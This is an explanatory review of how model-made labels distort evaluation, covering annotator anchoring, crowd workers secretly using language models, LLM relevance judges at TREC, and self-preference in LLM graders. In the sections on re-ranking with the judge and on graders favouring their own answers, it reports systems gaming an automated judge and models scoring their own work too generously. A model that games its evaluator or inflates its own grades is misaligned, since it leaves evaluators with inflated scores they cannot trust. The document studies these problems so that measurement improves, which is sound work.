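Assistance is easiest to justify when the suggestions are good and someone can check the answer. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 medical students and graduates to mark medical terms in hospital notes and link each one to an entry in a vocabulary of over 400,000 concepts. With a list of ten suggestions, they took a median of 3 seconds per term, compared with 6 seconds with only a search box. They also found and correctly linked 80% of the terms, compared with 76% without suggestions. That difference was not significant, and with five to seven people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest harm. When a difficult term had no correct suggestion, people realised this and searched for themselves 85% of the time.

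For a third group in the experiment, the researchers removed the correct concept from the list for a random quarter of the less obvious terms. This group got 53% of those terms right, while the other two groups got 76%. They also searched less often on these terms than on the difficult ones, apparently because they had learned where the suggestions were usually good and checked less there. If so, annotators may be especially likely to miss a reliable model's rare mistakes. Beck and colleagues saw no such effect after three correct suggestions, but three may be too few to build trust. Levy's participants worked for four to five hours.

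*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) also reports benefits. Annotators without special expertise were more accurate and agreed with each other more when they saw suggestions, and they still corrected many of the model's mistakes. The gain in accuracy is better evidence of a benefit than the gain in agreement, because annotators who see the same suggestion agree more even when it is wrong.

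Getting more labels faster can outweigh a small bias in training data, but in a test set the same bias directly distorts the score of the model that made the suggestions.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

One remedy is to collect the annotator's answer before showing the model's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people read testimony in mock criminal cases and judge how likely the defendant was to be guilty. In one of the three cases, a supposed AI system contradicted the testimony. In that case, 66.2% of the people who gave their judgment before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who gave it afterwards.

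The advantage mostly disappeared at the next step. Once the first group had seen the AI's assessment and could confirm or change it, 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step, and the difference was not significant. Because judging first did little for the final answers, a project that uses this method should keep the first answers as its reference labels. Baltay's data support this, since the students' first answers in the AI session were exactly as accurate as their answers in the session without AI, at 60.4% against the repository's labels.

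Annotators who judge before seeing the model's suggestion also lose the help that a correct suggestion gives. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of the people who saw its assessment first got both right, against 35.1% of those who judged first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, tries to get the benefits of both orders. Its annotators see the model's output only after a first judgement, and an expert later reviews the disagreements. The model found some examples that people had missed, such as an Italian speaker's "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which it took as a sign that the speaker is vegetarian.

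Asking annotators to judge before they see the model's suggestion does not always take longer. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that radiologists who had to record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's findings spent no more time on the task than those who saw the findings at the start. But a radiologist has to look at the image in either case. Annotators who would otherwise correct a model's outline or sentence parse have to produce the whole thing by hand, which loses most of the time the suggestion would have saved.

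Having a second reviewer check the accepted label is a weaker safeguard. Yang and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, repeated checks of an existing label can't distinguish a correct label from a wrong one that a shared bias supports. They also show when a newly made label can distinguish the two.

### Working without suggestions

The most direct way to measure how far suggestions move labels is to compare the assisted labels with those of a control group that sees no suggestions, as both Berzak's and Schroeder's teams did. Both groups label the same items, so a difference between their labels can't come from one group having easier items. The comparison doesn't correct the assisted labels, but the control group's labels can serve as the test set.

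It takes less work to hide the suggestion on a random share of items and compare the model's scores on items with and without suggestions. With 10,000 items, 1,000 of them without suggestions, and a model that is right about 80% of the time, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. An inflation of four points would usually show up, but one or two points could easily go unnoticed. None of these experiments tested this as a routine safeguard. Levy's experiment comes closest, although it removed only the correct option and left the rest of the list. Hiding suggestions may also make annotators less motivated and more bored, since Beck and colleagues cite evidence of this effect when people return to working alone after AI help. The unassisted items can later help correct the model's score statistically, but only if no model output has influenced their labels.

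### Letting people write the criteria

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes a different division of labour for judging long answers to a query. An expert reads answers from several anonymous systems in random order and highlights or notes the information that a good answer should contain. A language model rewrites each note as a question, which the expert can edit. The model then checks every answer against every question. Dietz aims to avoid anchoring while sparing experts from scoring long texts unaided, which is tiring and produces inconsistent results.

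The tool is a prototype, and the paper does not measure whether it reduces anchoring or improves the labels. Models can also still influence the labels in some ways. An expert who writes criteria while reading the systems' answers may overlook a point that every system left out. The matching model may also make some of the same errors as the systems it assesses. The same concern applies to TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems in which models now help judge relevance. The tool shows the expert which passages would match a question before the question is final, which can expose bad wording but also encourages the expert to fit the wording to the model.

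### Annotators who use a model unasked

Control groups and hidden suggestions work only if annotators who are shown no suggestion don't consult a model themselves. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to summarise abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated around 30%. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. These estimates are old, and summarising is an easy task to hand to a model, so they are a poor guide to how often annotators use models to choose labels today.

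Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers produced with language models. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers had missed some cases. Their studies were most often meant to evaluate model outputs (58%), where copied answers do the most harm. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI on the survey.

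Phelim Bradley, chief executive of the recruitment platform Prolific, argues in an open letter that the alarm about automated agents goes beyond the evidence. His company tested 5,200 participants on ten platforms and detected agents at rates of 1% or less on all but Mechanical Turk. Prolific has an interest in this result. The figure also covers only software that completes a survey by itself, not people who consult a chatbot.

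If annotators in the control group secretly use a model, a study can underestimate how much assisted labels inflate measured accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% and its measured accuracy on assisted labels is 80%. If the control annotators copied 30% of their labels from the same model, the model would score 72% on the control labels. The inflation would then appear to be 8 points instead of the true 20.

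Copying from a model is hard to detect in labels because a multiple-choice answer has no writing style. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, therefore look for information that a model could not have supplied. They collect a language model's answers and group the questions by its answer. Within each group, they measure how often a worker agrees with another worker on the same question, and subtract how often the two agree across different questions. The score is about zero for a worker who copies the model, because giving the same answer throughout a group makes the two rates equal. It is positive for a worker who reads the questions, because they agree with other careful workers more often on the same question than across different ones.

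In tests on two real datasets with simulated cheaters, this method performed better on mixed crowds than the alternatives. It works best when the researcher's model is the one workers copied. It is designed for people who copy or guess on some questions and answer the rest honestly. Its guarantees are much weaker for workers who form an opinion, look at the model's answer and then combine the two.

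## What happens when the same model ranks search results and judges them?

Some researchers who test search systems now use a language model's labels directly, without an annotator who could reject them. Many search systems also use language models to rank their results, so the same model can end up judging its own ranking.

### How researchers score a search system

A test of search systems needs a collection of texts, a set of queries, and judgments of how relevant each text is to each query. The best-known tests are those of TREC, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises every year. Teams submit ranked lists of results, called runs. NIST's assessors then grade passages, usually from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

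The most common score is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a system for putting the most relevant passages near the top. In its simplest form, each passage contributes its grade, divided by a number that grows with its rank:

DCG = sum of grade / log₂(rank + 1)

NDCG divides this sum by the highest sum that any ordering of the judged passages could reach, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a query has two relevant passages, with grades 3 and 2, and a system puts them in first and third place. Its sum is 3/1 + 2/2 = 4. The best possible ordering would give 3/1 + 2/1.585 = 4.26, so the NDCG is 0.94. Researchers usually count only the top results, such as the first ten for NDCG@10.

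### Pooling and the leave-out test

Later tests were modelled on the Cranfield experiment of the 1960s, in which assessors judged every document in the collection (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, 2025). That is impossible with modern collections, one of which has 138 million passages. TREC's organisers instead pool the top results of many systems, and assessors judge only the passages in the pool. The usual scores count all other passages as irrelevant.

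Pooling already creates mild circularity, because a passage can count as relevant only if some contributing system ranked it highly. A later system gets no credit for any good passages it finds that nobody judged. The circularity is mild because a person still grades each pooled passage, so a contributing system gains nothing from its bad results.

In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested several re-rankers, models that reorder the results of a simpler search method, on older TREC queries. For the 2021 queries, assessors had judged 97% of the top ten results from a re-ranker called RankLLaMA-7B, but only 76% of those from the newer Rank1-7B. Rank1 scored lower, and the team thinks this is probably because many of the relevant passages it found had no judgments. Neither re-ranker existed in 2021, so the penalty for unjudged results depends on how much a new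 system's results differ from those of the systems that contributed results for judging.

Researchers have long used a leave-out test to check how badly a pool treats newcomers:

1. Choose a team and find the passages that only its runs brought into the pool.
2. Delete the judgments of those passages, as if the team had never taken part.
3. Score the team's runs again and compare the new scores with the original ones.
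4. Repeat this for every team.

If the scores barely change, the pool is probably complete enough for a similar new system. The test is less informative about an unusual system, because the teams it removes often resemble others whose runs still cover most of the same passages. It also can't detect a biased judge, because deleting some judgments doesn't change the remaining grades.

### UMBRELA and the case for model-made labels

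A language model can quickly grade any passage, including those outside the pool, so it could remove the penalty for newcomers. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) introduced a free tool for this, based on a method Microsoft developed for Bing. The tool's prompt contains a query, a passage and descriptions of the four grades, with instructions for GPT-4o to consider the searcher's intent, how well the passage matches it and how trustworthy the passage is, and then output a single grade.

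The team tested UMBRELA on TREC data from 2019 to 2023. Its grades agreed only moderately with those of human assessors, with a kappa between 0.31 and 0.37. But the two sets of labels produced similar rankings of the submitted systems by NDCG@10, with a Kendall coefficient between 0.87 and 0.94.

Some of the disagreements were probably human mistakes. For a query about the daily life of Thai people, an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about the Thai flag, and UMBRELA gave it a 0.

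TREC 2024 provided a stronger test because its queries were new, so GPT-4o could not have trained on the human judgments. The organisers ranked 77 runs from 19 teams using UMBRELA's labels and again using human ones, and the two sets of rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.89. They also tried having UMBRELA filter the passages before assessors judged them and, separately, having assessors revise UMBRELA's grades. Neither method produced rankings closer to the fully human ones than UMBRELA did alone. The organisers concluded that UMBRELA could replace human judgments for comparing runs.

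The cost of human judgments is a good argument for this. Assessors judged only 27 of the 301 queries in that test. If UMBRELA labelled all 301, the random error in a system's average score would shrink to about a third, but any bias in the labels would remain.

Assessors who revise a model's grades tend to stay close to them, as the experiments on anchoring showed. This may be why their labels agreed no better with independent human labels, so the result for assisted judging is weaker evidence against the value of human work than it may seem.

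How well a model's labels rank search systems also depends on the metric. *NormasTCU* (2026) tested model judges on documents in Brazilian Portuguese and found that the judges graded too generously. Their labels ranked systems acceptably by NDCG@10, but not by precision or recall, which ignore the order of results within the top ten.

### Why a high correlation can hide errors among the best systems

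Before UMBRELA, GPT-3.5's labels for runs from TREC 2021 had already given a high correlation coefficient of 0.86, but *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) still warned against abandoning human assessors. Clarke and Dietz, who both contributed to that paper, repeated the warning after TREC 2024 in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). They re-examined 75 of the 2024 runs and found much weaker agreement among the best ones. The coefficient was 0.89 for all 75 runs but only 0.51 for the top 20, so the two sets of labels put about a quarter of the pairs in that group in opposite order. The run that ranked first with UMBRELA's labels ranked only fifth with human labels.

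Both figures can be true because 75 systems form 2,775 pairs, and only 190 of those pairs compare two of the top 20. If a judge ordered the top 20 at random and got every other pair right, the coefficient would still be about 0.93. But a researcher with a new method usually wants to know whether it beats the best existing ones, which depends on the pairs at the top.

System rankings can correlate highly with human-based ones even when the labels are poor. In *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) gave UMBRELA's prompt to FLAN-T5-large, a small and much weaker model. On the 2023 data, its grades agreed with human grades barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.06), yet the system ranking based on them had a correlation coefficient of 0.87, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4o.

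This can happen because a system's score averages over many passages and queries, so mistakes unrelated to a particular system largely cancel out. As in the copying formula, the ranking changes when the judge's mistakes help some systems more than others. That is most likely when a system uses the judge, or a similar model, to order its results.

The 0.51 does not prove that UMBRELA was biased. The best systems often have similar scores, and with only 27 queries, a second group of human assessors might have changed their order too. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences could be noise, but it is hard to know how much without a second set of human judgments.

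The same uncertainty affects the 2025 TREC test. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) used five models from several companies as judges, and scored 46 runs with the models' labels and with human judgments on 22 queries. They describe the automatic labels as a reliable substitute for human judgments when comparing runs.

For the ten runs that did best with human labels, the published NDCG@30 scores from the two sets of labels agree on the order of 34 of 45 pairs, which is again a coefficient of 0.51. But the human scores of the runs in sixth to ninth place differ by less than 0.003, so 22 queries are too few to say which of them is best. One of the organisers' runs used a Qwen3 re-ranker, and one of the five judges was also a Qwen3 model. That run came seventh with both sets of labels, so there is no visible sign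 that the related judge helped it.

### Re-ranking with the judge

Clarke and Dietz mainly object that grading relevance is the same task as re-ranking. A team can have the model grade the team's results, then submit them sorted by grade. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues compare this with BM25, an old method that ranks texts by matching words. If researchers declared BM25's top ten results relevant, BM25 would get a perfect score for its top ten, which nobody would accept as a test.

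Clarke's team had entered a run at TREC 2024 to show that this could work. The team collected the top 20 results from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them using a different prompt from UMBRELA's, and then had the model compare the best ones in pairs. The final run ranked fifth with UMBRELA's labels but 28th with human labels, so a team can benefit without using the judge's exact prompt.

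Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to re-rank its results:

1. They took each submitted run and looked up the grades that UMBRELA had given its passages during the official evaluation.
2. They reordered the passages by grade, keeping the original order where grades were equal.
3. They scored the new lists with the same UMBRELA grades.
4. They scored the same lists again with the human judgments.

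With UMBRELA's grades, 12 systems had an NDCG above 0.95. With human judgments, the same 12 scored between 0.68 and 0.72.

The near-perfect scores follow from the procedure, because once a list is sorted by UMBRELA's grades, no other ordering of the same passages can score higher under those grades. A system can then lose points only for highly graded passages that it failed to find, so the test no longer measures how well the system ranks the passages it does find.

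The simulation also reduced the agreement between the two system rankings:

| Systems compared | Kendall coefficient, original runs | Kendall coefficient, re-ranked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

These falls are harder to interpret than the inflated scores. Giving every system the same final step makes the systems more alike, which makes them harder for any judge to rank. Among the top 20, most of the disagreement was there before the re-ranking. Clarke and Dietz report a coefficient of −0.40 for the top five, which means seven of the ten pairs were reversed. Two unrelated orderings of five systems would give a coefficient that low or lower about a quarter of the time.

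Re-ranking with UMBRELA also made the systems better, consistently raising their scores under human judgments. Another run from Clarke's team, which used a language model to re-rank the organisers' baseline, moved from ninth to fourth place on human labels. Developers therefore have a good reason to build a judge into their systems even if they don't intend to game the test. But the UMBRELA score overstates the improvement, and a ranker that is better than UMBRELA loses points wherever it correctly departs from UMBRELA's grades.

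Few of the TREC 2024 systems contained a judge similar to UMBRELA, so the TREC 2024 correlation supports using UMBRELA for a broad comparison of systems without such a judge. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues point out that good results on existing systems don't show that a judge will recognise the best future ones.

The simulation is an extreme case because the same stored grades ordered the results and scored them. A system with a different model or prompt would usually gain less. But the ranking could be more distorted if only some teams used the judge, because the others would drop in rank even though their results were no worse. Clarke's GPT-4o run gained 23 places in a contest where few others had done anything similar.

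### Re-rankers as their own judges

The simulation covered one judge, while Meng and colleagues tested the same problem with eight re-rankers from three families: monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1. They turned each re-ranker into a judge by using its true-or-false output for a passage or by treating every score above a cutoff as "relevant". Each judge evaluated nine systems: BM25 alone and BM25 followed by each of the eight re-rankers. The team ranked the systems by mean average precision, a score for ranked lists that uses yes-or-no relevance.

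Each judge tended to give the highest scores to its own re-ranker and to others in the same family. The RankLLaMA-7B judge put RankLLaMA-7B first and the larger RankLLaMA-13B second, and the 13B judge reversed that order. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges also scored each other's families above Rank1, which they sometimes rated little better than BM25 alone. Unlike the other two families, Rank1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which may make its mistakes less similar to theirs.

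These judges would have passed the usual check of comparing their rankings of systems with human ones. When the team used them to rank all the systems that entered TREC between 2019 and 2021, the RankLLaMA-7B judge's rankings correlated with the human rankings at 0.86 to 0.89. Across all the team's tests, the re-rankers did better than UMBRELA in roughly 40% to 50% of cases. A judge can therefore agree well with people across a wide range of systems and still favour search results ranked by the same model.

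The study doesn't give a single figure for the size of the preference, and some of the preference may be justified. The two RankLLaMA models also came first and second on human labels in 2019 and 2021, so the RankLLaMA judges were largely right to put them at the top. The monoT5 judges' preference for monoT5 is better evidence of bias, because human labels put that family behind RankLLaMA in both years. Bias is hardest to assess for Rank1. It did worst of the three families on human labels, but pooling had probably lowered its score, so a judge that rates Rank1 highly may be less wrong than it looks.

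### Documents and a different model family

*DoGMaTiQ* tested two possible protections against circularity, in an evaluation of written reports rather than ranked lists. It scores each report by how many "nuggets" the report covers. A nugget is a question, with its answers, that a good report should address. A language model writes the nuggets from documents retrieved by a search system, so that each answer has a source.

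The test used 59 systems and 16 topics from TREC's 2025 RAGTIME track, for which people had written nuggets. The same software checked the reports against the human-written nuggets and the model-generated ones. The Kendall coefficient between the two resulting system rankings was 0.73 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the nuggets, but only 0.32 when Llama 3.3 did.

Ten of the 59 systems used Crucible, which generates nuggets with Llama and then writes a report around them. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) had shown that Crucible could score close to 1 when it had access to the nuggets and prompts used to evaluate it. In the RAGTIME test, Crucible's reports received inflated scores when Llama had also written the evaluation nuggets. The DoGMaTiQ paper concludes that the combination of basing nuggets on documents and using a different model family protected its scores.

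The model family probably mattered more than the documents, since the Llama nuggets also came from documents. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family, because Claude's nuggets were also better tailored to each request.

A smaller comparison suggests that circularity and nugget quality both contributed to Llama's lower coefficient. With only the top-priority run from each of 12 teams, the coefficient for Llama's nuggets rose from 0.32 to 0.49, while Claude's stayed near 0.75. The ten Crucible runs probably came from one or two teams, in which case this subset contained few of them. The rise is what one would expect if those runs had distorted the full ranking, and the remaining gap may reflect weaker nuggets. With only 12 runs, however, the coefficients are imprecise.

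The advantage of Claude's nuggets nearly disappeared when people also did the scoring for the reference ranking. Both versions had a coefficient of 0.51 against that ranking, and Claude's nuggets did better only on a variant that gives more weight to the top systems (0.38 versus 0.29). Even human-written nuggets with automatic scoring did not fully reproduce the human ranking, with an ordinary coefficient of 0.58.

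The human-written nuggets also depended partly on the systems. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), assessors drew on a pool of documents that the systems had retrieved or cited. If no system found an important fact, it was unlikely to become a nugget, and no system lost points for leaving it out.

Switching the judge to another model family helps only if the systems being tested don't use that family. According to the DoGMaTiQ paper, Crucible would likely get inflated scores from Claude's nuggets if it ran on Claude. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues suggest reserving one model family for evaluation, or using several judges and excluding any judge related to the system being scored. Both methods require teams to disclose which models their systems use. Some bias could remain even then, because models from different families may share training data.

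## Do model graders favour their own answers and those of related models?

Evaluators use model graders for much more than search results. Graders also mark essays, computer programs and medical advice, usually in one of three formats:

- In a pairwise comparison, the grader reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one.
- In direct scoring, it reads one answer and gives it a mark, for instance from 0 to 10.
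- In rubric grading, it checks an answer against a list of requirements and decides yes or no on each.

The verdict then serves as the reference label. This label is circular if the grader wrote one of the answers or resembles a model that did. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that early studies justified model graders mainly by showing that their scores correlate with people's. A grader can pass that test and still favour answers from related models, as some of the re-rankers in the previous section did.

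Model graders have been suspected of favouring their own answers almost since they were first used. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues listed this "self-enhancement" among the graders' biases in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. A year later, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models that were better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. Since then, researchers have mostly argued about how much of the measured preference is bias.

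### Why a raw preference proves little

A grader may prefer its own answers because they are better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a rival's 99.4% of the time, and Qwen 3.8 27B did so 18.8% of the time. The other graders also ranked Opus's answers highly and Qwen's poorly, so these rates don't by themselves show that Opus is more biased than Qwen.

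The team therefore kept the answer fixed and changed the grader:

rank bias = average place from the seven other graders − place from the answer's own author

One can work out both places from the win rates and average ranks in the paper.

| Model | Average place from its own grader | Average place from the other seven | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
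| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight graders favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Opus's bias was smaller, at 0.97 places, but it could hardly have been larger because the other graders already ranked its answers second on average. Rank bias is therefore a poor way to compare graders whose answers differ in quality.

It also can't show which graders are right. The physicians' review of the answers is unfinished, and Sol may have credited its own answers for merits that the other graders missed.

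Comparing raw marks instead of rankings would have led to a different conclusion. Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other graders did, but its marks for them were 0.75 points lower on a scale of 0 to 5. The most likely explanation is that Terra marks all the models' answers harshly.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A grader from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. No model graded its own answers, so the study measures family preference rather than self-preference.

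The Qwen and Yi graders each favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 points, relative to the support the other three graders gave the same answers. The Qwen grader supported Qwen's answers 62.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the other graders. The Yi grader supported Yi's answers 49.7% of the time, compared with 42.1%. Comparing a grader's support for its own family with its support for other families is simpler but misleading, because it also reflects differences in answer quality. By that measure, the Qwen grader appears biased by 16 points (62.0% against 46.0%) and the Yi grader appears unbiased (49.7% against 50.1%), because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families' and Yi's were the weakest.

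By this measure, all four families showed a preference, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. For rough comparison, neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that uses model graders, were typically 1.1 points apart.

Awuni's team also added human verdicts on 248 of the pairs to a regression, and the family effect was almost unchanged. This check is useful because the human verdicts are independent of the graders. However, the two annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48), and a regression that uses such a noisy measure of quality can't account for every real difference between answers.

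### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and computer programs allow a more direct test because their answers can be checked. On such tasks, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but those answers were mostly better. Harmful self-preference, where a model favours its own wrong answer, persisted particularly on items the model itself answered poorly.

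That finding has another possible explanation. A grader that could not solve a problem may be guessing when it marks the answers, in which case it would vote for its own wrong answer about half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. Wherever the grader's own answer was the inferior one, they replaced it with another model's equally inferior answer and asked the grader to vote again. They measured self-preference as the difference between the two votes.

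The team reran four earlier studies with this control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In the paper's introduction, they attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the graders' uncertainty, but in the abstract they apply the same number to the results that stayed significant, so the figure is hard to use.

The results for the Qwen 2.5 family are more informative. On open-ended prompts, the smallest model voted for its own inferior answers with a probability of 49.8%, and the largest one tested with a probability of 22.3%. But the smallest model was just as likely to vote for inferior answers that were not its own, so its self-preference was about zero (−0.2 percentage points), compared with 11.9 points for the largest. The raw figures therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order, and self-preference actually grew with size from the 3-billion-parameter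 model upwards. These models are old, and a panel of three other models decided which answers were inferior. Still, the trend is a reason not to assume that the apparent bias of today's much stronger graders also comes mostly from guessing.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether clear-cut requirements would prevent the bias. They used twelve models and two benchmarks that a program can check: IFEval, with instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, where each requirement is that a program passes a particular test. Among the requirements that an answer fails, they measured how many the grader wrongly passes, then took a ratio:

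self-preference ratio = wrong passes for the grader's own answers / wrong passes for unrelated models' answers

where each part is a rate and 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but few were clearly so. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio was 20.2, GPT-oss-120B's 6.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1.8 and Qwen 3 235B's 0.8.

GPT-5 was the most accurate grader, right on 97% of the tests, so it rarely passed another model's faulty program. The ratio's denominator is therefore tiny, and a ratio of 20 does not mean that GPT-5 passes most of its own faulty programs. Also, GPT-5 had already missed the bugs in its own programs when it wrote them.

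Some of those bugs are also hard for every grader to find. When the team had five graders from different families vote, including GPT-5, the panel still wrongly passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 has one vote, so at least two unrelated graders must have made the same mistake each time. The team tried to allow for difficulty by comparing answers that the twelve graders found about equally hard to mark. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands but fell to zero in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest band.

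No program can check the answers in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, so Pombal's team used the majority vote of five model graders as the reference. After accounting for each grader's usual leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Two Llama 4 models, however, wrongly passed their own failures less often than other models' failures. The reference is circular because each grader's family contributed a vote. Excluding the GPT family from the vote raised GPT-5's bias ratio from 1.5 to 1.7, so the published HealthBench figures probably understate its bias.

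Rubrics did limit the damage compared with pairwise comparison, which produced a much stronger self-preference on IFEval. They were no better than direct scoring.

### Matching answers by quality

Another approach is to compare answers of similar quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. For each model, they measured how often it picked its own answer over an equally good one in both presentation orders. They subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it picked a designated answer when neither was its own.

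The results ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the average across the 20 models was 0.02. Eight models significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly favoured others.

"Equally good" here means equal according to the ratings of two other models, and those ratings differed by more than 0.25 on just over half of the answers. Three experts grouped a sample of the answers and agreed with the matching about 80% of the time.

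The baseline also removes less than the paper claims. Each pair of outside answers counts twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the grader chooses consistently. This corrects for the order of presentation but not for style. A grader that prefers long answers, and writes them, will still appear to favour itself. Rank bias has the same limitation. Whether a grader favours its own answers or just their style hardly matters for a benchmark, since the model gains either way, but it matters to anyone trying to find the cause.

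### When self-preference disappeared

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) excluded the models' own wording by having ten models choose story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. Each model made 30 selections of 20 ingredients. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one. Even without that wording, a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection half the time, compared with one time in ten by chance.

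Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. Adjusting for how good each model's selections were and how strict each grader was left an advantage of 0.18 points. The advantage fell to 0.003 without two graders that had barely distinguished between selections. With all ten graders included and the effect allowed to differ between them, the advantage was not significant either.

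In a second experiment, the team told the graders that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Half of these labels were false. Selections labelled as the grader's own scored 0.43 points higher than the same selections labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Most graders raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's.

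Labels also affected how the models graded ordinary text. The models graded research proposals, some their own and some by other models, after a separate model had rewritten them all in a more uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale compared with the "other" label, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1.

### How the results fit together

The blind result is compatible with the other studies if self-preference works mainly through wording. The graders in Ansari's, Pombal's and Yang's studies read their own text. Chae's graders read sentences that people or other software had written in advance, so the bias may have disappeared because the graders' own wording was absent.

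In Chae's experiment, as in Yang's, an average near zero can include graders with strong biases in opposite directions. Before adjustment, the gap between own and other selections in Chae's experiment ranged from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen model, and the graders still differed considerably after adjustment.

Some of those differences seem to belong to the model family, since three studies with different methods and model versions put three families in roughly the same order:

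| Family | Excess choice of own answer (Yang) | Self-preference ratio on HealthBench (Pombal) | Extra support for own family (Awuni) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.15 to +0.18 | 1.03 to 1.16 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | +0.09 to +0.12 | 0.96 to 1.12 | 7.6 points |
| Llama | −0.15 to 0.00 | 0.71 to 0.80 | 3.4 points |

Self-preference also depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative score in Yang's study and a ratio slightly below 1 on HealthBench, yet it clearly favoured its own programs on LiveCodeBench. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a grader's self-preference in one study applies to their own test.

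Labels changed scores in Chae's experiment, but in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, showing graders the name of the model behind every answer slightly reduced rank bias, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Chae's label, "your own selection", states authorship outright, whereas a product name identifies an answer as the grader's own only if the grader can recognise its own name. Hiding the names is not enough to remove the bias, which was about as large in the medical study without them.

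### Proposed causes

The explanation with the most support is that graders favour familiar wording. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, and it gives a high one to text like its own. Dietz and colleagues suggest that graders in effect treat that probability as a measure of quality. Awuni and colleagues tested this by recording how predictable each answer was to each grader. Per token (a word or part of a word), answers from the grader's own family were about twice as predictable as answers from other families. Adding predictability to the regression shrank the family effect by 61%.

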